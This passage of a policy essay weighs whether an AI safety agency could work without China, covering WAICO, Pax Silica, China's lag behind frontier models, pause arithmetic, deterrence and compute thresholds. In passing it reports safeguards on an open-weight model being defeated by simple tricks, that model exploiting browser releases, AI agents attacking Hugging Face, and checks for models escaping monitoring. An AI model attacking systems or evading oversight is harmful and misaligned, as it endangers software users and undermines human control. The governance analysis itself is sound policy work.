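Good terms might not be enough to persuade China to join. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The Chinese policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The ministry was reacting to an executive's essay, and China might respond more carefully to a formal offer from governments. But Xiang's complaint would apply to most allies-first plans, since they rely on the same lead to get China to negotiate.

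Beijing also objects in principle. A position paper it took to the UN in July 2026 argues that countries should respect one another's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths of technological development. Jordan Ryan (2026) does not take China's side in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, but he makes a related argument. He thinks people will not regard rules as legitimate unless those who must follow them helped write them. He adds that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, including those in countries the founders do not trust. Ryan would begin with a UN process on verification.

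China has, however, accepted rules that others wrote. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect, and the World Trade Organization in 2001, after 15 years of negotiation. The nuclear treaty let China keep its weapons, and the trade organisation gave it more secure access to foreign markets. These cases suggest that Beijing cares about what it gains from an agreement as well as who wrote it. A share of about 1% in an American-led project is a much poorer offer. Fifteen years would also be far too long to wait if AI keeps advancing at its present rate.

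The founders could shorten the wait by involving China before it joined. IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, while countries with national AI institutes work on their own guidelines and on verification. If the allies then copied the joint guidelines into their charter, China would join an agency with some rules it had helped write.

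While the seat stayed open, the allied states would be competing with WAICO, China's own organization, which grew from 29 signatories to 38 in its first month. As WAICO grows, China has less reason to join their agency late.

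## The case for separate blocs that merge later, and China's own organization

An American-led agency and a Chinese-led agency could also form separately, and neither government would need the other's consent. Each agency would write rules that its own members could accept, and the two would link their work later. Although China would not be a founder of the American agency, it would enter any merger with its own organization and could bargain over the joint charter as an equal. WAICO might become that organization, but Chinese officials present it as open to everyone.

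### China's position on who should govern AI

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China said that every country has an equal right to develop AI, opposed exclusive groups that would hold others back, and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern the technology. *China's AI alliance keeps growing* notes that China also asked countries that supply AI abroad to respect their customers' national sovereignty. In an action plan published in July 2025, China backed the scientific panel the UN was then planning and called on governments to share information about AI safety threats.

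Chinese officials have kept to these themes. Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, said in June 2026 that China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and rejected exclusive development models and technological monopolies, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). A month later in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Capelouto's *Token diplomacy* (2026). Xi did not name the United States, but Washington cites national security to justify its limits on chip sales to China.

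The argument for this position is that a few countries control the best chips and models, and if they also write the safety rules, they can use safety as a reason to keep everyone else behind. Figures from the UN's scientific panel support the worry about concentration. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. But those figures also make China an odd spokesman for the excluded, since all other countries combined have only about 10%.

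China's idea of digital sovereignty, meaning each country's right to choose its own technological path, would make it harder for an agency to enforce strict rules, because a government that took the idea literally could refuse a cap on training or a visit from foreign inspectors. Sovereignty need not rule out such limits, since states limit their own freedom whenever they sign a treaty, and China objects mainly to limits that others impose. The phrase also appeals to governments with different aims. European officials, for example, mostly use it to mean control over their own infrastructure and data.

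### How WAICO came into being

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on July 26, 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion.

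On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". António Guterres attended the ceremony and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, Xinhua reported. His presence gave the organisation some standing, but it is not part of the UN. China is therefore hosting a second channel while telling other countries that the UN should be the main one.

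The first members reportedly included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy signed. Participants in a closed discussion in July noted that few African countries had taken part, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

CCTV News reported that eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The total had reached 38 by August. China's foreign ministry calls all 38 founding members, although nine of them signed a text that the others had already adopted.

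China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, which made China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government followed with a resolution published on November 18 and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Sputnik. WAICO already had a secretariat in Shanghai, but in November Chinese officials were still talking about preparing it to operate.

Beijing's official summary of the agreement omits how members vote, what they pay and how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. The legislature's one-sentence decision omits these terms too. Knowing them would make the extent of China's control much clearer. If WAICO decides by majority, its members could formally outvote China, but they might hesitate to do so if Beijing pays most of the budget. A Western government thinking about joining or sending an observer would need to know the voting rule and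 China's share of the budget.

### Whether WAICO would restrain frontier AI

WAICO's early plans are mostly about spreading access and skills. At its launch, Xi offered 5,000 training places to people from developing countries and announced cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). The places will be spread over five years, or about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. When China ratified the agreement, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, Xinhua reported.

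Participants in the July discussion described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy, has written that Chinese AI diplomacy lacks substance. That judgement may be premature, since only two countries are known to have ratified WAICO, but nobody has yet pointed to a WAICO rule that would slow a developer down.

Chinese companies have so far done more than WAICO to spread Chinese AI. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's open Gemma models during 2026. Countries that join WAICO for cheap AI would have little reason to support limits on releasing models, and no agency can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

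Beijing might restrict model releases for its own reasons. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. Laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, so officials may not have settled the policy. Such limits would make WAICO less attractive to its members but would also bring Chinese practice closer to what a safety agency might require.

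WAICO is better suited to setting standards than to licensing. The first task Ma Zhaoxu gave it was to draft guidelines. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference for the Asia Society, heard several Chinese contacts volunteer support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the IAEA and possibly tied to the UN. He also found that Chinese regulators mostly use "safety" to mean control of information, so WAICO's guidelines might cover political content in more detail than dangerous capabilities.

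The emphasis on access does meet a real demand. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. Among those who wrote, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An American-led agency that offered governments only restrictions would therefore struggle to compete with WAICO for members.

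### Washington's groupings

The United States has built its own groups around supply chains and economic growth. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The members signed a nonbinding declaration on securing their supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after that summit, and the total had risen to 25 by August.

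Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement. The grouping therefore brings together almost all the most important countries in advanced chipmaking, and it could put great pressure on AI developers elsewhere. Its projects are much more modest. In July the State Department offered funding for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million to develop a system for speeding chips and minerals through customs. The system will start as a pilot in Panama's ports.

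At the same June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity that commits them to a pro-growth approach. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but most readers would have understood that they were the target. As of August, the department had not sent the letter.

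Neither American grouping regulates frontier models, so Washington currently has no agency to merge with WAICO. The allied network of AI safety institutes would be a better starting point, since its members have already worked out common testing methods. Pax Silica could provide leverage and the network could provide expertise, but governments would still have to agree on rules and who would enforce them.

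Both powers attract partners largely by promising access. Since the export controls on Anthropic's models, many Pax Silica signatories have wanted reassurance that they can keep using American frontier AI. China offers models that nobody can switch off from abroad once a country has downloaded them. In July, a State Department spokesperson replied that Chinese promises of partnership lead to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and poor technical standards.

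### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

China and the United States both take part in two UN processes on AI that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. A late draft of the rules for both, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limits them to non-military AI. This limit makes it easier for rival powers to take part but leaves out some of the uses they fear most.

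The panel presented its first report to the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the report more useful to two blocs that disagree about policy, since both could cite the same findings when setting their own limits.

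All 193 UN member states had seats at the Dialogue, but China put much more effort into Geneva that week than the United States did. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. At a UN technology summit in the same city, a large Chinese delegation promoted open models to ministers from developing countries. Neither government has given the Dialogue any power over developers. The Dialogue also may not last, because the General Assembly gave the panel three years but has so far scheduled only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

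The UN could also link the blocs through money and training. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN training network. These plans overlap with WAICO's. Graylin thinks Beijing intends WAICO to compete with the UN, but he also thinks WAICO's work would fit well with the proposed fund. He recommends that outsiders send observers to WAICO and help with its technical standards, because a boycott would leave the subject to China.

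### How two blocs could become one

The main advantage of separate blocs is that both could start immediately, while the members of a single agency might spend years arguing over its charter. Neither China nor the United States could block the other's project, whether an American-led testing regime or WAICO's guidelines. Each side would train evaluators, learn which rules its companies can follow, and bring in countries that distrust the other side. By the time they negotiated a merger, both would have functioning institutions and some evidence about what works.

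The blocs could begin by exchanging incident reports. Once they agreed on what to report, each would collect reports from its members and pass on those that met the threshold. WAICO's 38 members would learn about dangers that a private channel between Washington and Beijing might not reveal to them. Even friendly governments have to work to agree on common definitions. California and New York have coordinated theirs because different methods could make their reports impossible to compare.

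Graylin describes a proposal, made at a Shanghai session on AGI cooperation, that drew on the law for disputes across national borders. Countries with different legal systems can deal with each other without identical laws, but they need agreed ways to translate between their systems and decide whose rules apply. The proposal's precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted common signals and rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies and keeping their own fleets and chains of command.

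Mutual recognition would go further. If a laboratory in one bloc tested a model for, say, its ability to help design a biological weapon, regulators in the other bloc would accept the result. Developers would save the cost of a second test, which would give them a commercial reason to support the link. But they would be tempted to choose whichever laboratory's test was easier to pass. To prevent this, the blocs would need to use the same tests and rerun some of them to check each other's results.

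Both sides have work that common tests could draw on. A Chinese government research academy launched an initiative in Geneva in July to pool methods for evaluating large AI models, and the allied network has its own guide. But American laboratories could repeat the other side's tests more easily, because they can download Chinese open-weight models. A Chinese laboratory could not fully check a closed American model unless its developer granted special access, which Washington would probably forbid.

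A full merger would come last, and it would reopen the questions about votes, money and inspectors that the blocs had postponed. It has little precedent. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led satellite organisation, never merged with its American-led rival, Intelsat. European trade is a more encouraging example. Seven countries outside the European Economic Community founded a separate trade association in 1960, and five of them later left to join the Community. But Norway, which stayed out of the Community and entered the single market in 1994, now follows most of the market's rules without a vote on them.

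China would want to avoid Norway's position. If the American-led bloc became much larger and richer, WAICO's members might adopt its rules one by one, leaving Beijing to follow a charter that others wrote. Washington would face the same problem if WAICO grew faster. Each side therefore has a reason to merge while the blocs are roughly equal, but also a reason to wait if it expects to pull ahead.

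### What could keep the blocs apart

Competition for members could discourage both blocs from writing strict rules. If an American-led agency began to license large training runs, countries that disliked the limits could turn to WAICO, and WAICO could advertise that it didn't impose them. The same would happen if WAICO set the limits. The blocs would then become able to sell and subsidise AI much faster than they became able to control it, and a merger would produce a larger body with weak rules.

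Standards also become harder to change over time, as companies build products around them, governments write them into contracts, and testers train on them. Participants in the July discussion thought China and the United States might split over standards for AI agents. If agents in each bloc identified themselves and recorded their actions differently, investigators would have trouble tracing an attack that crossed from one bloc to the other. The blocs could reduce this problem by agreeing on a few shared formats before either had much to rewrite.

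The same participants doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance until the United States and China cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. Linking the blocs would depend on that cooperation too. Separate blocs would give the two governments something useful to do while they were unable to agree, but dangerous models could appear before the blocs were linked.

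Several countries are trying to avoid choosing between the camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed WAICO's agreement three weeks later. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, seems comfortable using Chinese models for its localised systems. Tanzania signed WAICO's agreement at the end of July, but the head of its technology commission, Nkundwe Mwasaga, told Capelouto that he was developing a national model that startups could build on with either Chinese or American AI.

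These countries could help link the blocs because they would have to follow both sets of rules and would be harmed by any conflict between them. For example, Kazakhstan could propose a common incident form in both organisations or host a laboratory that both recognised, though it has little power to make either side agree. If Washington sent its letter and enforced it, Kazakhstan would have to leave one of the two, and the blocs would lose a shared member with a direct interest in bringing them together.

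## Whether rules that leave China out could contain catastrophic risk

An allies-first coalition and an American-led bloc would both have to operate for some time, perhaps years, with no control over Chinese developers. Whether their rules could still contain catastrophic risk depends on how far behind those developers are, how fast they would advance if the companies ahead of them stopped, and which catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent.

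### How far behind China is

The best open-weight models are Chinese and anyone can test them, so researchers usually estimate China's lag by comparing open models with closed American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. Moonshot had also been selling access to the model since late October, when only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on one widely used index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

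The average lag is steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives it as about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026.

The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more for catastrophic risk than most of what general tests cover. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* reports eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones. Developers can train towards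 questions they have seen, so the private tests may be the better guide.

All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the public one.

The gap in compute is much larger than the gap in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. That gives the United States about seven times as much as China, or five times by the UN panel's figures, although Chinese companies narrow the difference by renting chips abroad. They also report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If the American stock has grown at that rate, the United States had China's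 present amount a little over two years ago.

The sevenfold American advantage in chips therefore amounts to a lead of about two years, but Chinese models are only three to seven months behind in most comparisons. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently or learning a lot from American work. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which does not improve their best models.

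### How long a pause would last

Suppose American developers stop at the frontier while Chinese developers are L months behind, measured at the speed the frontier used to move. If the Chinese developers then advance at a fraction r of that speed, they draw level after L/r months:

| China's lag when the pause begins | Full pace (r = 1) | Half pace (r = 0.5) | Quarter pace (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
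| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Scher and colleagues estimate six months for an American pause, which amounts to a six-month lag at full pace. They say it is unclear how long developers would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. Six months might therefore be a large or a very small part of the time remaining.

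A government would probably end a pause before its rival caught up. If Washington insisted on keeping a lead of M months, the pause would last (L − M)/r months, where L is the rival's lag in months and r is its pace as a fraction of normal. With a six-month lag and a rival at half pace, keeping a two-month lead would shorten the pause from twelve months to eight.

Slowing down can preserve a lead for longer than stopping. If China starts L months behind and continues at a fraction r of its former speed, while the leaders continue at a fraction s of theirs, it catches up after L/(r − s) months, or never if r is no greater than s. For example, if China is six months behind and keeps three quarters of its former speed, it catches up in eight months if the leaders stop completely. If they slow to half speed, they stay ahead for 24 months, but they also make a year's worth of progress. Amodei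 wants roughly this trade-off.

### What would change China's pace

Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for example by distillation (training one model on another's answers). If the frontier stopped advancing, they would soon have nothing newer to copy, and r should fall, though nobody knows by how much. This autumn was a small test. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, three US security agencies took action against it, and Chinese developers released little of note for more than two months. Some people concluded that copying had been driving Chinese progress, but 佘 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since Moonshot improved its model while the defences were in place. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to original changes in its architecture.

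K3.1 Pro is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it probably has the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, as Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It would then have inherited whatever K3 had absorbed from American models. A new base model trained entirely after the defences were in place would be better evidence.

Chips also affect r. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and began judging applications case by case. In November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced restrictions that reversed this change. A Chinese company planning a two-year project can hardly rely on American supplies after that, so it has a reason to buy Chinese chips even when they are worse.

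China's domestic chips do not yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips. It has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Export controls are also the main thing the allies could trade, but using them this way conflicts with keeping r low, because it requires a willingness to sell chips. In the January arrangement, the Trump administration sought a share of the revenue but did not ask China to limit its training runs. Selling chips on those terms raises r and leaves the administration with less to offer in later talks. But keeping the controls forever gives Beijing no reason to restrain itself and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They would be most useful as leverage if Washington said, while China still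 needed the chips, which limits China would have to accept to get the controls lifted.

The value of r could also exceed one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI progress may speed up as AI takes on more research into algorithms, even if training runs do not get much larger. If Chinese laboratories automated their research during an American pause, r could rise to 1.5, and a three-month lag would last only two months.

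### Misuse of models anyone can download

A criminal who wants help with an attack can use the most capable model that will help. If American models refuse, the criminal can use a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Events in 2026 show the limits of restraint by American developers alone. In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks defeated the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent researchers have also found the model dangerous.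 In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

So Anthropic's restriction delayed wide access to this kind of ability by about four months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open models made such restrictions pointless. That seems too strong, since defenders used the time to find thousands of flaws that attackers might have found first. But the restriction only delayed access, and a rule requiring every non-Chinese developer to do the same would have delayed it by about as long.

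A delay helps more when defenders can act quickly. Software companies can often fix a flaw in days or weeks. New vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take much longer, so a few months' warning would do less good against a biological weapon. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

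A ban on releasing model weights would achieve even less if it applied only to non-Chinese developers. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in Raschka's comparison, about three months further than Kimi. Banning it would mostly have sent its users to Chinese models, which anyone with bad intentions could already have used.

Chinese developers can also restrain themselves voluntarily. Before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, it measured how well the model could write working exploits and reduced that ability. But Z.ai had been much less careful two months earlier. The danger from open weights depends on the least careful of the capable developers, so restraint by most Chinese companies would not be enough.

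### Accidents, races and hostile states

Rules that leave China out look more effective against accidental loss of control. This risk is greatest where the most capable systems run, which for now is mostly in the United States. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, were OpenAI's. A rule that slowed or supervised only non-Chinese developers would therefore reduce the risk immediately.

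After L/r months, a Chinese laboratory would reach the same level and face the same risk. The outcome would then depend on what researchers had learned during the pause and whether the laboratory used it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer reaching some level of capability today would have a 10% chance of losing control disastrously, and that another year of safety research would cut this to 4%. If the pause lasted a year and the Chinese laboratory adopted the new methods, the world would be much safer than without the pause. If it ignored them, the pause would have postponed the 10% risk and moved it to another country. The risk might even be higher if the Chinese laboratory was less careful than the one that had paused.

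The race that leads companies to cut safety work is partly an American problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Chinese developers were unusually quiet in those weeks, so competition among the three American companies probably explains much of the hurry. A common rule for all three would remove some of that hurry, because none would lose customers to the other two by testing for longer.

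That benefit would be harder to keep as China caught up. Each month of Chinese progress would strengthen American companies' argument for relaxing the rule, and they would press it hardest when the models were most dangerous. Beijing's reaction is hard to predict. It might see an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead, or feel less need to hurry.

Hostile state use is different because a government would be using AI to cause harm on purpose, for example by attacking another country's power grid. Rules that bound only non-Chinese developers would not stop the Chinese government from doing this, and would increase its relative strength if they narrowed the American lead. However, Chinese membership might not help much either. A safety agency would probably let its members keep the models they had, and governments spy on each other even when they belong to the same organisations. Good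 cyber defences and the threat of retaliation protect a country whether or not its rival is a member.

### Containing China without admitting it

People who think the allies could manage without China point to three things the allies can do that don't require Beijing's consent: deny China the best chips, protect their own model weights from theft, and threaten to disrupt any Chinese project that becomes too dangerous.

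The security of model weights gets less attention than chips, but a pause depends on it completely. If Chinese agents stole the most capable American model, L would immediately fall to zero, and a pause planned for two years would bring no further benefit. American companies can improve security on their own, and an agency could require it of every member. Better security also protects against accidental leaks and criminals, so the allies would want it even if China joined.

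The best-known argument for deterrence comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It works as follows:

1. A state that was first to build a vastly superior AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
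2. Its rivals would regard either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project.
3. They could spy on it, sabotage its training runs by hacking, and in the last resort attack its data centres.
4. Data centres are large and fragile, so sabotage is much easier than protecting against it.
5. Each state knows this and therefore does not make the attempt.

"Superintelligence Strategy" combines deterrence with investment in domestic chipmaking and tight control of chips and weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. If its argument is right, China would be restrained by how the United States might respond, even without signing an agreement. The United States would be restrained in the same way, so the plan does more than contain China. An American-led project to build AGI could provoke Chinese sabotage even if its founders had left membership open to China.

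Deterrence is a poor substitute for membership. A state has to know which actions would bring an attack, but AI progress is gradual, with no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable. If the two governments agreed on such a point, they would already be negotiating rules. The threat might also be hard to believe, since an attack on a data centre in China could lead to war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also applies to only one deliberate project at a time. It would not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3, and it would do little about an accident in an unmonitored laboratory.

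These tools are therefore most promising against a large state project, which would need many chips in a few places over many months. Frontier AI may no longer require this.

### Whether controlling chips still works

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to fast improvement in algorithms. Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used more compute.

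A training run of 10^26 operations does not need many chips. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of that length would take roughly 29,000 chips. Broadcom, which makes AI chips designed with Google, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which is enough for such a run, and no plausible tightening of export controls would take away the chips it already has.

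In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN called this very bad news for agreements that depend on tracking compute. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that better methods would now allow Anthropic to match it with about 10^26. If those guesses are right, the most dangerous models may still need a great deal of compute, but the amount needed to match one falls by a factor of three within a year or so.

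The disclosure also weakens the case for some proposed limits. China could stay under Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP and still train a model like most of the 2026 Claudes, which used less than a tenth of that. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 is much safer in this respect, though they expect models trained at that scale to become more capable too, perhaps much more so. McCandlish says Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June, because one at 10^26 could miss some powerful models.

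Chip controls still limit the total amount of AI work a country can do. Besides the final training run, a laboratory needs compute for earlier experiments, for the many failed attempts, and for serving its users. If AI agents begin to do most AI research, the number of chips a country has will also determine how many agents it can run. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation for AI research. So export controls probably lower r, even though they can no longer prevent a Chinese company from training a particular model.

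*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan thinks this measure has serious drawbacks if used alone, in part because developers could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, the second stage, which it does not capture. Anthropic would also look at what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the development work AI is doing.

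Exporters don't need Beijing's permission to count the chips they ship to China, but they cannot find out from abroad how much of Moonshot's research its own models are doing, or whether an unreleased model can evade the company's monitoring. As compute becomes a less reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, rules will have to depend more on facts that only insiders can see, which strengthens the case for getting China's agreement.

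### What would settle the question

Better evidence on r would help most. It will come when Moonshot or another Chinese company releases a new base model trained entirely after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. If the model comes out three or four months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3 did, copying was not very important, and an American pause would be short. If it is a year behind, Chinese developers depend heavily on American models and would slow down when those models stopped improving.

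Developers could also report how much compute they used for the first model to show a particular dangerous ability, and researchers could track how much a second developer needs to match it six months later. If the compute needed for a serious biological or cyber capability falls to 10^25 FLOP, about 2,900 H100s would be enough, and neither export controls nor the threat of sabotage could reliably keep that capability from a country of China's size. If the compute needed stays above 10^27 FLOP, the allies could hold China back for much longer.

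For misuse, the best measure of restrictions is how defenders use the delay. Software companies could publish the share of serious flaws they fix before an open model becomes able to exploit them. A high share would justify restrictions even if they last only four months. Governments would need a separate test for biology, such as whether they could approve and distribute a vaccine within the same period.

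Those who insist on Chinese membership also need to show that it would change what China does. If China signed the charter and cheated, its developers would catch up just as fast as if it had stayed out. Membership would make a pause longer only if Beijing kept their rate of catching up close to zero and the other members could tell.

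## What happened when the Soviet Union was in or out at the founding

Between 1944 and the 1970s, the United States and its allies set up several international bodies, and each time they had to decide what to do about the Soviet Union. Sometimes Moscow helped write the charter, sometimes it refused, and sometimes others wrote it first. Two of these efforts aimed to create an agency for atomic energy, which, like AI, is useful to industry and dangerous in war. The first, in 1946, would have put both superpowers under strict controls, and it failed. The second produced the IAEA, whose statute imposed almost no obligations on either of them.

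### The Baruch Plan

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* recounts an early argument for starting with the two main powers. In September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson urged President Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. He thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a group of nations seriously, and he warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase their distrust. Truman instead made a joint declaration with Britain and Canada and then took the matter to the UN.

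The Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, provided that the Security Council, where it had a veto, directed the commission's work. So Moscow took part in the talks from the beginning, along with eleven other governments.

The American plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee concluded that inspectors could not reliably police dangerous nuclear plants while national governments ran them, so an international authority should own or manage the plants. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the plan on 14 June 1946 and added a demand that the authority be able to punish violators without any country vetoing the punishment. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working.

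Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order on behalf of the Soviet Union. Countries would sign a convention banning atomic weapons, destroy their existing ones within three months of its taking effect, and then work out the controls. Each order favoured the side that proposed it. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory and hand over its uranium under Baruch's plan while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's plan would have the United States disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret.

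The dispute over the veto was just as hard to settle. Baruch thought the controls would be worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. But the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes, so Moscow saw an authority without vetoes as one the West would run.

The Soviet position moved a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned in October 1946 that its stance was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. In June 1947, the Soviet Union proposed a plan for reporting and inspection. Fischer compares the plan to the system that countries without nuclear weapons accepted two decades later, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans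 and their allies found the plan inadequate.

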